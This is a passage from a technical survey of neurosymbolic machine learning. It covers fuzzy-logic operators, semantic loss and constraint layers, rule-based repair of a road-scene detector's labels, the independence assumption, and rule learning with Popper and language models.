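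The difficulty is that fuzzy logic has several versions of "and" and "or", which give different answers. This is what the three common ones make of the street scene:

| Version | a and b | a or b | Truth of "stop" | Derivative for pedestrian | Derivative for red_light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
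| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |

The Gödel version passes a gradient to only one concept, the one with the higher score. If the picture shows a red light and no pedestrian, but the pedestrian score happens to be higher, a "stop" label raises the pedestrian score and gives red_light no gradient. The Łukasiewicz version passes the same gradient to both concepts, but the gradient disappears too early. With scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the truth of "stop" is already 1, so training on that label stops while both scores are still near 0.5.

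The product version gives the same answer as weighted model counting here because each concept appears only once in the rule. The two methods can give different answers when a concept appears twice. For example, "pedestrian and pedestrian" should have the same probability as "pedestrian", 0.49, but the product version gives 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24.

Repetition in a rule is often less obvious than "pedestrian and pedestrian", which nobody would write. "Stop if there is a pedestrian and a red light, or a pedestrian and no red light" means the same as "stop if there is a pedestrian", but the product version gives the longer wording a different truth value, 0.43. Its result therefore depends on how the rule is worded, and traffic rules mention pedestrians many times. The Gödel version gets "pedestrian and pedestrian" right but gives "pedestrian or no pedestrian" a truth value of 0.51, when it should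 be 1.

Researchers still use these operators because they are fast and easy to differentiate. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, use the product version in a system that learns to play Atari games by imitating people. A reasoner chains rules over facts such as close(player, enemy) to choose a move. They train the detector first and then freeze it, so the gradients change only the rules' weights.

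### Learning colours and shapes from questions

The digit reader learned ten concepts from one fixed rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) learns from questions about CLEVR images, so each training example has a different rule. An example consists of an image, a question such as "What is the shape of the red object?", and the answer, "cube". Unlike NS-VQA, the concept learner needs no labelled object properties or annotated programs.

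A detector draws a box around each object, and a network turns each box into a list of numbers, or vector. A learned function, ShapeOf, converts this into a second vector that describes only the shape. The concept "cube" is a learned vector too, and the probability that object o is a cube depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

P(o is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

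Here cos measures how similar two vectors are in direction, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. Before training, v_cube is an arbitrary vector. When the answer to a question is "cube", training moves v_cube and the shape vector of the object it asks about closer together.

As in NS-VQA, the question parser translates the question into a program. NS-VQA's filter for "red" keeps or drops each object, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. The concept learner's filter instead gives each object a probability of belonging to the set, such as 0.97, 0.02 and 0.10 for three objects. Later steps use these probabilities, so gradients from the error in the final answer can reach the vectors. The choice of program is still discrete, so the parser is trained with reinforcement learning.

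At the start of training, the system can neither recognize "red" nor translate a question into the correct program. Mao and colleagues therefore trained it first on simple questions about single objects, then on relations between objects, and finally on complex questions. They found this order essential.

Training used 5,000 images with 20 questions each. The results were:

- 98.9% of CLEVR questions answered correctly, the same as the purely neural MAC and below NS-VQA's 99.8%.
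- About 99% accuracy in recognising colours, shapes, sizes and materials. Spatial relations came out lower, because no CLEVR question asks about them directly.
- 98.7–98.9% on scenes with more objects and on longer questions than those in training. Rivals dropped to between 90.9% and 94.5%.
- 93.9% on images containing purple objects, after 100 images with this new colour.

The concept learner's clearest advantage is that it needs less training data. With 10% of the training images, it scored 98.9%, while MAC fell to 67.3% and the best variant of any rival reached 68.4%, a lead of about 30 points. A later article by three of its designers, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025), puts the lead at 14%, but the 2019 results don't support that number.

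Some of the advantage comes from what the system gets in advance. Mao and colleagues trained its object detector on 4,000 images with marked boxes and wrote the language of operations by hand to fit CLEVR. When cubes and cylinders came in separate colours during training, the system, like NS-VQA, judged shapes by colour if it learned everything from those images. It reached 98.9% on the swapped colours only when Mao and colleagues trained its colour and shape functions beforehand and kept them frozen.

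On real photographs with human-written questions, the concept learner did about as well as MAC and a simple neural baseline. Its large advantage was limited to the artificial scenes, where a small, known vocabulary covers everything in the picture.

### Why exact answers become expensive

Two concepts make four possible worlds, 20 make about a million, and 50 make about 10¹⁵. Compiling the formula into a circuit often avoids going through them all, but for some formulas the circuit grows exponentially, and no known method is fast on every formula.

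Much of the difficulty comes from overlap between the alternatives. In an image with five objects, the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" involves 20 ordered pairs, any of which could make the answer yes. The same red shape appears in four of these pairs, so the circuit has to represent which alternatives share which facts to avoid counting a world twice.

In the 2019 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per example to build the circuit for digit addition and 0.002 seconds to run the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, building took 1.3 seconds and running took 0.05 seconds. They saved much of the building time by reusing circuits. All pairs of digits with the same sum share a circuit, so digit addition needs only 19. Reuse would probably help less with road scenes, because the number of objects keeps changing, which changes the formula.

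Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared DeepProbLog with more recent systems. Their visual task was the question about the red shape and the blue circle, on small artificial images with a handful of objects. These are the times per example, in milliseconds:

| System | Digits, training | Digits, testing | Shapes, training | Shapes, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
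| DeepProbLog | 5.8 | 3.2 | 755 | 364 |
| Scallop | 6.5 | 2.4 | 13 | 23 |
| DomiKnowS | 37.7 | 2.3 | 81 | 61 |
| LEFT | – | – | 6 | 3 |

On digits, DeepProbLog is about as fast as Scallop. On shapes, it trains 57 times slower, and at 364 milliseconds per image it could process fewer than three frames per second. Street scenes contain more objects than these images and require more than one rule.

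Scallop saves time by keeping only the most probable proofs, where a proof is a set of facts sufficient to establish the answer. The street scene has two proofs of "stop", one from the pedestrian and one from the red light. If Scallop keeps both, it computes a probability of 0.72. If it keeps only the best one, it computes 0.49, and only the pedestrian score receives a gradient, as in the Gödel version of fuzzy logic. Dropping proofs can make the computed probability too low and can also exclude the correct proof from training. For example, two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways. Early in training, the network rates all ten about equally, so if Scallop keeps only three, it will usually drop the true pair.

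Other systems give up something else:

- LEFT evaluates its rules with a soft logic similar to fuzzy logic, and it handles only questions about images and similar tasks.
- DomiKnowS can draw random samples of worlds in place of counting them all. If the rule holds only in rare worlds, the samples may contain none of them, and then there is nothing to learn from.
- A-NeSI, a method from 2023, trains a second neural network to predict the result of the count. The prediction is quick even for large problems, but it can be wrong.

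Exact methods are also improving. DeepProbLog writes out the whole formula for a query before counting. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) presents a procedure that checks whether the facts considered so far already decide the answer. In the street scene, the decision is already "stop" in the branch where a pedestrian is present, so the procedure can skip the red light there.

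### Are the concepts independent?

All the probabilities so far assume that the concepts are independent given the image. Once the network has processed the image, knowing whether there is a red light would not change the probability it gives to a pedestrian, even though the two may be related in reality. This makes the calculations much easier, because with n concepts the network has to output only n numbers instead of a probability for each of the 2ⁿ worlds.

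van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the cost is too high. Their example is a traffic light with the rule that red and green are never on together. Suppose the network can't tell which of the two is on. It should give 50% to "only red" and 50% to "only green". But if it gives each light 0.5 independently, it also gives 25% to both being on, which the rule forbids. The probability of obeying the rule is 1 − P(red) × P(green), and this reaches 1 only if one of the scores is exactly zero. Training on the rule therefore pushes the network to be certain that one of the lights is off, without any evidence about which.

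A general proof shows that a network that predicts concepts independently can satisfy a rule with certainty only by becoming certain about enough concepts to guarantee it. Under the street rule (stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light), the network must be certain of at least one of the two. If the image shows that one of them is present but not which, a network that gives each a probability of 0.5 gets P(stop) = 0.75, so training keeps pushing it towards a certainty that the image doesn't justify.

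They also show that training can get stuck. If the sum of two digits is 1, the digits are either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Both are perfect solutions, but a network that treats the digits as independent can only move from one to the other through worse answers. If it starts out leaning towards the wrong pair, it may never leave it. Without the independence assumption, the network could gradually shift probability from one pair to the other without its answers getting worse.

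Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the problem came from the training, because the traffic-light analysis used only examples that obey the rule. They repeated the test in DeepProbLog, using handwritten digits as lights (1 for on, 0 for off), and included examples that break the rule. The networks learned to recognise each light almost perfectly, though they were told only whether each pair obeyed the rule. When the rule-breaking examples were removed, the networks classified both lights as off for every input.

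They also argue that independence doesn't limit what a system can express, because DeepProbLog is a full programming language. If a reflection might raise both scores in the street scene, a programmer can add a fact for the reflection and make both concepts depend on it.

The reply is convincing about the missing examples, and the street task has both kinds of example, since drivers both stop and go. But the test was easier than the street task, where both networks receive the whole image. In the test, each network received only the image of its own light, so the network for red could not have learned to respond to green.

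In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken and colleagues used a task whose examples don't determine which digit is which. The system gets two images, each a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates only whether they differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the same answers. All 20 independent networks learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them had swapped the digits, with full confidence.

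A network that represented the uncertainty correctly would give each reading 50%. A network that predicts each digit independently can't do this, because a probability of 0.5 for each digit gives each of the four combinations 25%, which makes its answers no better than a coin toss. A network with a separate output for each combination, trained with a different loss, did learn to split the probability evenly between the two readings. Programmers can add dependencies to a DeepProbLog program, but reportedly they rarely do. A system by Ahmed and colleagues computes exact answers quickly without assuming independence.

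Both sides agree that independent probabilities can represent the truth when an image fully determines its concepts, as a clear photograph of a pedestrian does, because each concept then has a probability of 0 or 1. The independence assumption fails when the image leaves real doubt. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with part of its view blocked.

Suppose a lorry partly hides a traffic light, so the detector can tell that it is lit but not which colour. If the detector gives red and green independent scores of 0.5, those scores imply a 25% chance that neither light is on. In many places, drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, so a program with that rule would give weight to a situation that the image already rules out.

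## How can logical rules correct a detector's output?

In DeepProbLog and related systems, a rule derives an answer that the detector does not give, such as "stop". Other rules only exclude certain combinations of labels. For example, a hybrid system can use the rule "a traffic light is never red and green at once" to keep a detector from reporting both colors for the same light.

Suppose a detector gives one traffic light a score of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports both. If the scores are independent probabilities, there are four combinations:

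| Red | Green | Probability | Allowed? | Share of the allowed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes | 0.31 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.21 |

The probabilities of the allowed combinations add up to 0.58, which is the weighted model count of the rule. The detector has assigned the other 42% to combinations that can't happen. Developers can correct this during training, in the network's last layer, or after the network has produced its output.

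### A penalty in training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues turned the count into a penalty in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017):

semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds) = −ln 0.58 = 0.54

The penalty is zero if all the weight lies on allowed combinations, and it grows without limit as that weight shrinks toward zero. Training multiplies the penalty by a chosen factor w and adds it to the ordinary loss, which compares the scores with the labels. DeepProbLog uses the same calculation for a "stop" label, but here the answer is always "the rule holds", so the penalty can also be computed on unlabelled images.

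In the example, the penalty's gradients are 0.6/0.58 = 1.03 for red and 0.7/0.58 = 1.21 for green. Both are positive, so the penalty lowers both scores, and it lowers green faster because green has the lower score. It therefore favours the higher-scoring colour, even if that colour is wrong. If the label is "green", the ordinary loss raises the green score, with a gradient of −1/0.6 = −1.67. With w above about 1.4, the penalty outweighs this, and the first training step lowers the green score on a picture of a green light. The green score soon starts to rise, because the label also pushes the red score down hard, but the initial drop shows why w should not be too large.

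Xu and colleagues proved that their loss is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements, including that a stricter rule never gives a lower loss. For instance, requiring the light to show exactly one of the two colours also forbids "neither", so the total probability of the allowed outcomes drops to 0.46 and the loss rises to 0.78. This requirement also means that two wordings of the same rule always give the same loss, which fuzzy logic does not guarantee. When Xu and colleagues wrote one of their own rules in fuzzy logic, one wording gave a constant value and another a nearly constant one, so the network could learn nothing from either.

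The first test used the rule that every image of a handwritten digit shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the images labelled, it raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%, because a network trained on plenty of labels almost never breaks such a simple rule.

The penalty helped more with a harder rule. The network had to mark the links that form the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some links missing, and the rule required the marked links to form an unbroken path. The penalty raised the share of outputs that met this rule from 7% to 70%. Even with the penalty, only 28.5% of outputs were the correct path, and 30% still broke the rule the network had trained on.

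### A last layer that excludes forbidden combinations

A penalty has no effect once training is over. To get a guarantee, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues replaced the network's last layer in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022). For a combination of labels y and an image x, their layer computes

P(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the weight the network gives the combination, c is 1 if the rules allow it and 0 if they don't, and Z is the total weight of the allowed combinations. In the traffic-light example Z is 0.58, and the last column of the table shows the layer's output. The most probable combination is "red only", at 0.48. The layer divides by Z, while the semantic loss uses −ln Z as a penalty.

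The layer can also represent uncertainty about whether a half-hidden traffic light is red or green, which independent scores cannot. If red and green each score 0.5 and the rule is that exactly one colour is on, the layer gives 50% to "red only" and 50% to "green only". Ahmed and colleagues also build q from several sets of independent scores, so that it can learn which labels tend to occur together even where no rule connects them.

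They tested the layer on the small grid and on 12 × 12 terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where the network has to find the cheapest route between two corners:

| | Small grid: valid path | Small grid: correct path | Warcraft: valid path | Warcraft: correct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.0% | 5.6% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 78.2% |

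The layer's paths were always valid, as the mathematics guarantees, and they were also correct much more often. Still, 62% of them on the small grid and 22% on the Warcraft maps were wrong. The mistakes on the maps were mild because the wrong routes had a total cost close to that of the correct one, but a wrong colour for a traffic light can't be nearly correct in this way.

When Ahmed and colleagues scored each map square separately, the layer did worst, at 96.3% against 97.7% for each of the two other methods. Scoring labels one at a time can hide the benefit of getting the whole combination right.

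A layer that guarantees its output satisfies a rule will enforce the rule even when it is wrong. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, study rules that language models write, some of which are wrong. They point out that if a faulty rule excludes a combination that occurs, the layer can never predict it, however clear the image. The same rule in a semantic loss only biases the training.

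The layer also hides conflicts in the network's scores. Suppose the scores are 0.99 for red and 0.9 for green, so 89% of the weight lies on the impossible combination. The allowed combinations have a total weight Z of only 0.109, and dividing by it raises "red only" to 91%. A later component would see a confident red light. Training through the layer does not fix this, because the layer discards the weight on forbidden combinations and the loss does not penalize it. The system could pass Z along with the answer to warn later components that the detector's scores conflicted.

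### Repairing the finished output

The third method leaves the network unchanged, so it suits a company that cannot or does not want to modify its detector. Giunchiglia and colleagues take the labels that pass the threshold and, if those labels break a rule, search for the allowed set that requires the least change.

The first version of the method counted changes. In the example, removing "red" and removing "green" each take one change, so the count doesn't favor either. The next version gave each change a penalty. For a removal, the penalty is the label's score multiplied by a measure of how reliable the network is on that label. If the network is equally reliable on both, removing "green" has the lower penalty, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. If its reliability is 0.4 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", the penalties are 0.28 and 0.36, so the method removes "red" instead.

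No known method quickly finds the lowest-penalty repair for every set of rules, but a standard solver took at most a millisecond with the rules and labels tested.

When a detector gives a box no labels, the repair with the fewest changes always makes it a traffic light. Two of the road rules require every box to have an agent, meaning some kind of road user or traffic light, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. A car also needs an action, so turning an unlabelled box into a legal car takes three changes, but a legal traffic light takes only one. This may be one reason why the repair lowered the accuracy of all six networks tested.

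### The test on road video

The data came from *ROAD* (2021), in which Singh, Akrigg and colleagues labelled videos from the Oxford RobotCar collection, filmed from a car. Khan's *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) gives totals of about 560,000 boxes and 1.7 million labels, or about three labels per box.

The 41 possible labels can form 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, different label sets. The 243 rules that Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote allow only 4,985,868 of them, about one in 440,000. More than 90% of the six networks' predictions broke at least one rule.

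Giunchiglia and colleagues measured accuracy with frame-level mean average precision (frame-mAP). A predicted box counts as correct for a label if it overlaps enough with an annotated box that has that label. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, and 0.75 if the shift is a seventh.

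For each label, the boxes are then ranked by score. Suppose the data contain two red lights, and the three boxes with the highest scores for "red" are right, wrong and right. The fraction of boxes so far that are right is 1 when the network finds the first light and 2/3 when it finds the second. The average precision for "red" is the mean of these two values, 0.83. Frame-mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all the labels, usually multiplied by 100.

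These are the results for the network that scored highest at IoU 0.5 without rules:

| Version | Frame-mAP at IoU 0.5 | Frame-mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 30.56 | 15.97 |
| Repair weighted by reliability and score | 30.78 | 16.03 |
| Rule penalty in training | 31.78 | 17.26 |
| Rule penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | 17.27 |

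The penalty here used fuzzy logic rather than the semantic loss. It accounted for 1.00 of the 1.03 points gained at IoU 0.5 but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. The repair eliminated all violations but added almost nothing to accuracy.

The weighted repair changed more than nine predictions in ten, yet the score stayed at 30.78. Frame-mAP ranks boxes separately for each label, so it doesn't measure whether the labels on one box are consistent with each other. A competition on the same data at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *ROAD-R 2023* (2023), addressed this in one of its two tasks. According to its instructions, *Getting Started*, that task accepted only label sets that obeyed every rule.

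The one-point gain is also fragile. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried nine ways of using the rules on each network, with several penalty weights and thresholds, and reported the best settings. The best of the nine beat the plain network every time, but which one was best varied between networks, and one network gained only 0.19 points. Choosing the best of many variants produces some gain by luck alone.

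### What the rules cover

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together, such as car and bus, or traffic light and turning left. Another 27 connect actions with agents. For example, only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross. The remaining two are the ones that label empty boxes as traffic lights.

All of these rules apply to a single box in a single frame. If one box shows a red light for the car's lane and the box next to it shows a green light for the same lane, no rule is broken. The rules also cannot connect one frame with the next. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a network that labels a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. A repair would have to remove one of the colours from the second frame. If it removed red, the light would seem to change instantly from red to green, but no rule would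 be broken. A pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box has no labels for the rules to correct.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also dropped every rule that any annotation in the data broke. "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" was never a candidate for a hard rule, because people cross elsewhere, and a detector that relied on it would do worst on the pedestrians a driver doesn't expect. They dropped other rules because the annotations were wrong. For example, nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, but some boxes have both labels. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues find it odd to train a network on data known to be wrong, and would rather write the rules before collecting the data, so that the rules can be used to catch such errors.

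The filter has a side effect on the test. Since every annotation obeys every rule, a repair can never exclude the correct answer. On a new road nobody can be sure of that, and some of the surviving rules look doubtful even in Oxford:

- One rule states that a cyclist cannot brake. The label "brake" covers slowing down with brake lights lit, which probably explains why no cyclist in the data has it. If a detector correctly noticed that the cyclist ahead was slowing down, the repair would have to delete either "brake" or "cyclist".
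- Another states that a red traffic light cannot be amber. British lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. The annotators must have picked one colour each time, and a detector that reported both lit lamps would be "corrected" to one.

Both are facts about how people labelled these videos, and a system that treated them as facts about traffic would sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one.

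### Where rules help most

Computing a penalty for all 243 rules takes a lot of memory because the program has to check each rule for each of the tens of thousands of candidate boxes in a frame. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz found that the standard implementation could handle at most 40 rules on a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory. Since no rule mentions more than 15 of the 41 labels, they stored only the labels that each rule uses, which let all 243 rules fit in memory.

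They then trained one network on different shares of the labelled video, with and without a fuzzy-logic penalty. The table gives the frame-mAP at IoU 0.5 for the best of three versions of the penalty:

| Share of labels used | No rules | With penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 3.95 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 34.07 | 2.51 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 0.82 |
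| 100% | 33.39 | 34.42 | 1.03 |

The rules help most when labels are scarce, as Xu and colleagues had found with digits. With the penalty, the network did nearly as well on a fifth of the labels as it did without the penalty on half of them. With all the labels, two of the three versions made the network slightly worse. The plain network also did a little better with 75% of the labels than with 100%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. All the scores come from the validation videos at the best point in training, so they are probably somewhat too high. They also aren't comparable with the 31.81 from the earlier work.

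Unlabelled video also helped. Stoian and colleagues trained the network on 10% of the data with labels and another 10% without, applying the penalty to both parts after a first phase of ordinary training. It scored 27.24, compared with 24.49 for the plain network trained on the labelled part alone.

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, consider the ROAD-R rules too simple to settle questions such as whether a better network would learn the rules by itself. They built a program that generates artificial tasks with rules of any chosen difficulty, and compared a plain network, which scores each label separately, with three improved versions. The first had a built-in correction layer. The second used a solver to repair the finished output with the fewest changes. The third never received the rules and predicted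 the labels one after another, taking the earlier ones into account.

It still did best. With 400 training examples, it got 9.4 percentage points more of the label sets completely right than the plain network. The solver's repair gained 6.1 points, and the built-in layer gained nothing. With 16,000 examples, the first two gains shrank to 3.9 and 1.7 points, and the built-in layer lost 1.3. The plain network broke the rules it found hardest in 10.5% of its predictions, while the version that predicted labels in sequence broke them in 1.1%.

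A traffic light shows why predicting labels one after another helps. A network that scores red and green separately can give both a high score. A network that predicts red first can use that prediction when it scores green, and if the two never appeared together in its training data, it will score green close to zero. The six road-video networks all scored their 41 labels separately, which probably explains some of their rule violations.

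The repair that makes the fewest changes improved accuracy here, although it had lowered accuracy on road video. Buleshnyi and colleagues counted completely correct label sets, whereas the road-video result used frame-mAP, which ranks boxes separately for each label. Their artificial data may also favour the method, because this same repair is one of the two ways their generator makes the data obey the rules.

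A network that predicts labels in sequence can still break a rule, even if it rarely does. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest using the solver to repair its output as the next step, which would combine the most accurate version with one that cannot break the rules. They have not yet tested this combination, and they did not include the semantic loss in their comparison.

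## Who supplies the concepts and the rules?

People wrote both the road-video rules and the DeepProbLog programs by hand. But few people who want to use a vision system can write logical formulas, so researchers have tried three alternatives. A search program can look for rules that explain labelled examples. A language model can translate a written description into a formula or write a short program for each question.

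| Source | What people still provide | Typical errors | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Every concept and every rule | Rules that miss a case or copy a quirk of the data | The standard for judging the others |
| Search over labelled examples | Concepts, facts about each image, labels, limits on the search | Rules that fit the examples by accident; searches that run out of time | Finds simple rules even from imperfect facts |
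| Language model translating text | Concepts and a clear description | Formulas that allow too much or contain syntax errors | The expert's exact formula on 16 of 18 tasks, for the best model and settings |
| Language model writing a program per question | Functions to call, often example programs | Wrong programs; missed or misread detections | More accurate than the same vision models alone |

### What experts write

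An expert's definition of a concept often works in only one setting. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player counts as left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, only the horizontal positions matter. In Skiing, the player has to be left of the midpoint between two flags. Earlier game-playing hybrids needed a person to write a separate function for each game.

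Translating a sentence into logic is also easy to get wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues use the example of a car that can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, and write the rule as:

(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

The formula forbids only one of the eight combinations of these three concepts, the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move. So it requires the car to move when the sentence only allows it to, and it permits driving through a red light. Most drivers would expect the reverse implication, forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear), which forbids the three combinations in which the car moves without both conditions being met. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that logicians also make this kind of mistake.

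In their survey of hybrids that use answer set programming, Rader and Russo list reliance on hand-written knowledge as one of the field's weaknesses. Some of these systems learn rules, but only after someone has heavily restricted which rules the search can consider.

### Finding rules from labelled examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) works backwards from examples to rules. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) gives the standard definition in two lines:

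B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

B is the background knowledge, such as the facts a detector found in each image, and H is the set of rules to find. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Together with the background knowledge, the rules must imply every positive example (E⁺) and none of the negative ones (E⁻).

Suppose we have facts about four dashcam images and know what the driver did in each:

| Image | Driver | Facts |
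|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped | A pedestrian on the road, a tree |
| 2 | Stopped | A red light, a tree |
| 3 | Drove on | A car on the road, a green light, a tree |
| 4 | Drove on | A pedestrian on the pavement |

Popper, an ILP system by Cropper and Morel, tries short rules before long ones. As *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes, it repeatedly generates a candidate, tests it, tries to combine the successful candidates, and uses the failures to narrow the search. On these images, the search would go roughly like this:

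1. "Stop if there is a green light" covers neither of the images in which the driver stopped. Extra conditions can only make a rule cover fewer images, so Popper skips every longer version of it.
2. "Stop if there is a tree" covers images 1 and 2, but also image 3. Any looser version would make the same mistake, so Popper skips those. A stricter version might still work.
3. "Stop if there is a pedestrian" wrongly covers image 4, and "stop if something is on the road" wrongly covers image 3.
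4. "Stop if there is a red light" covers image 2 and neither of the images in which the driver drove on. Popper saves it.
5. Among the longer rules, "stop if there is a pedestrian on the road" covers image 1 and neither of the drive-on images. Popper saves this one too.
6. The two saved rules together cover both stops, and no smaller combination does.

The result is a short program:

```
stop(I) :- contains(I, A), red_light(A).
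stop(I) :- contains(I, A), pedestrian(A), on_road(A).
```

The rules depend heavily on the examples. Without the car in image 3, Popper would have returned the shorter rule "stop if anything is on the road". The rules also depend on which concepts someone supplied. Without on_road, Popper would have returned "stop if there is a pedestrian and a tree", which fits all four images.

Adding concepts makes the search much larger. With 20 concepts, there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions for a single object and about 649,000 possible pairs of such rules. Users therefore have to tell Popper which concepts a rule may contain and how long it may be. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for a task that involves stacking blocks into towers. Popper learns a list of small rules in a fixed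 order, and later rules can use earlier ones as concepts.

### Learning rules from imperfect facts

Real detectors get some facts wrong. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, tested how much this matters on CLEVR-like scenes. They trained a detector with concept labels on 15% of the images, and it named 78.7% of the colours correctly. They then froze the detector and gave its output to Popper and three other learners, along with 5,000 images labelled according to a hidden rule. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of selected images that fit the rule with the share of images fitting the rule that were selected. A perfect score is 1.

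| Hidden rule | Popper | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| There is a large red sphere | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| There is a blue sphere and a yellow cube | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| There is a green metal cylinder or a yellow rubber cube | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| There are exactly two metal objects | 0 | 0.57 |
| All spheres are blue | 0 | 0.76 |

Popper scored 0 on the last two rules even with perfect facts. The conditions in its rules state that an object of some kind exists, so it probably had no way to count objects or express "all".

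The perfect scores probably measure whether Popper found the right rule, not how well the whole system classifies images. If the detector gets each colour right 78.7% of the time, it gets both the blue sphere and the yellow cube right only about 62% of the time, so even the correct rule would misclassify many images. In a separate test with different rules, poor facts did stop Popper from finding some of them. With concept labels on 1% of the images, it found "there is a yellow sphere" but ran out of time on "there is a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere". That rule needed labels on more than 25% of the images. Popper found "there is a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" only with labels on 75%.

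One way to handle wrong facts is to filter them. The system in *World2Rules* (2026) learns aviation safety rules from facts that pretrained models extract. It runs Popper on small batches of facts and discards any batch that no set of rules can explain. It then merges the remaining batches one at a time, and keeps a batch only if a single set of rules still explains all the merged facts. Finally, it drops rules that few examples support, which removes accidental patterns but could also remove a true rule about a rare danger.

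Another way is to make the search differentiable. Each candidate rule gets a weight, and training raises the weights of rules that lead to right answers, so one wrong fact lowers a rule's score without ruling it out. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) lists results for two such systems from Hikaru Shindo's group, αILP and NEUMANN, on CLEVR-Hans3. The training images in this dataset contain misleading coincidences, such as a shape that always comes in one colour, but the test images do not. An ordinary image network got 100% of the training images right but only 70.3% of the test images. With full concept labels, αILP got 97.5% of the test images right and NEUMANN 97.4%.

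### Translating text into formulas

Many rules already exist in writing, such as in traffic codes. In October 2026 Bortolotti and colleagues released auto-nesy-bench, which tests whether language models can turn such text into formulas. Its 18 tasks include sudoku, sums of handwritten digits and the ROAD-R road rules. The language model gets a description of the rule and a list of concepts with their meanings, and must return a formula. If the formula has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and another try.

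The score compares the combinations that the two formulas allow:

F1 = 2 × (allowed by both) / (allowed by the expert + allowed by the model)

For the green-light rule, the expert's formula allows seven combinations, the reversed one allows five, and they have four in common. The benchmark measures agreement with the expert, who can be wrong, so a model that wrote the reversed formula would score 8/12, or 0.67, even though its version is closer to what the sentence means.

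Bortolotti and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with detailed descriptions. The best, gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 of 0.786, but 7.8% of its formulas had syntax errors. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.040, while the later 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.706. None of the models had more than 117 billion parameters, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

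Averaged over all the models, F1 was 0.33 for brief descriptions and 0.46 for detailed ones. Someone still has to know the rule well enough to spell it out, though they can do so in English. Models also did better when they wrote Python code for a constraint library (0.575) than when they wrote the numeric format that logic solvers read (0.364).

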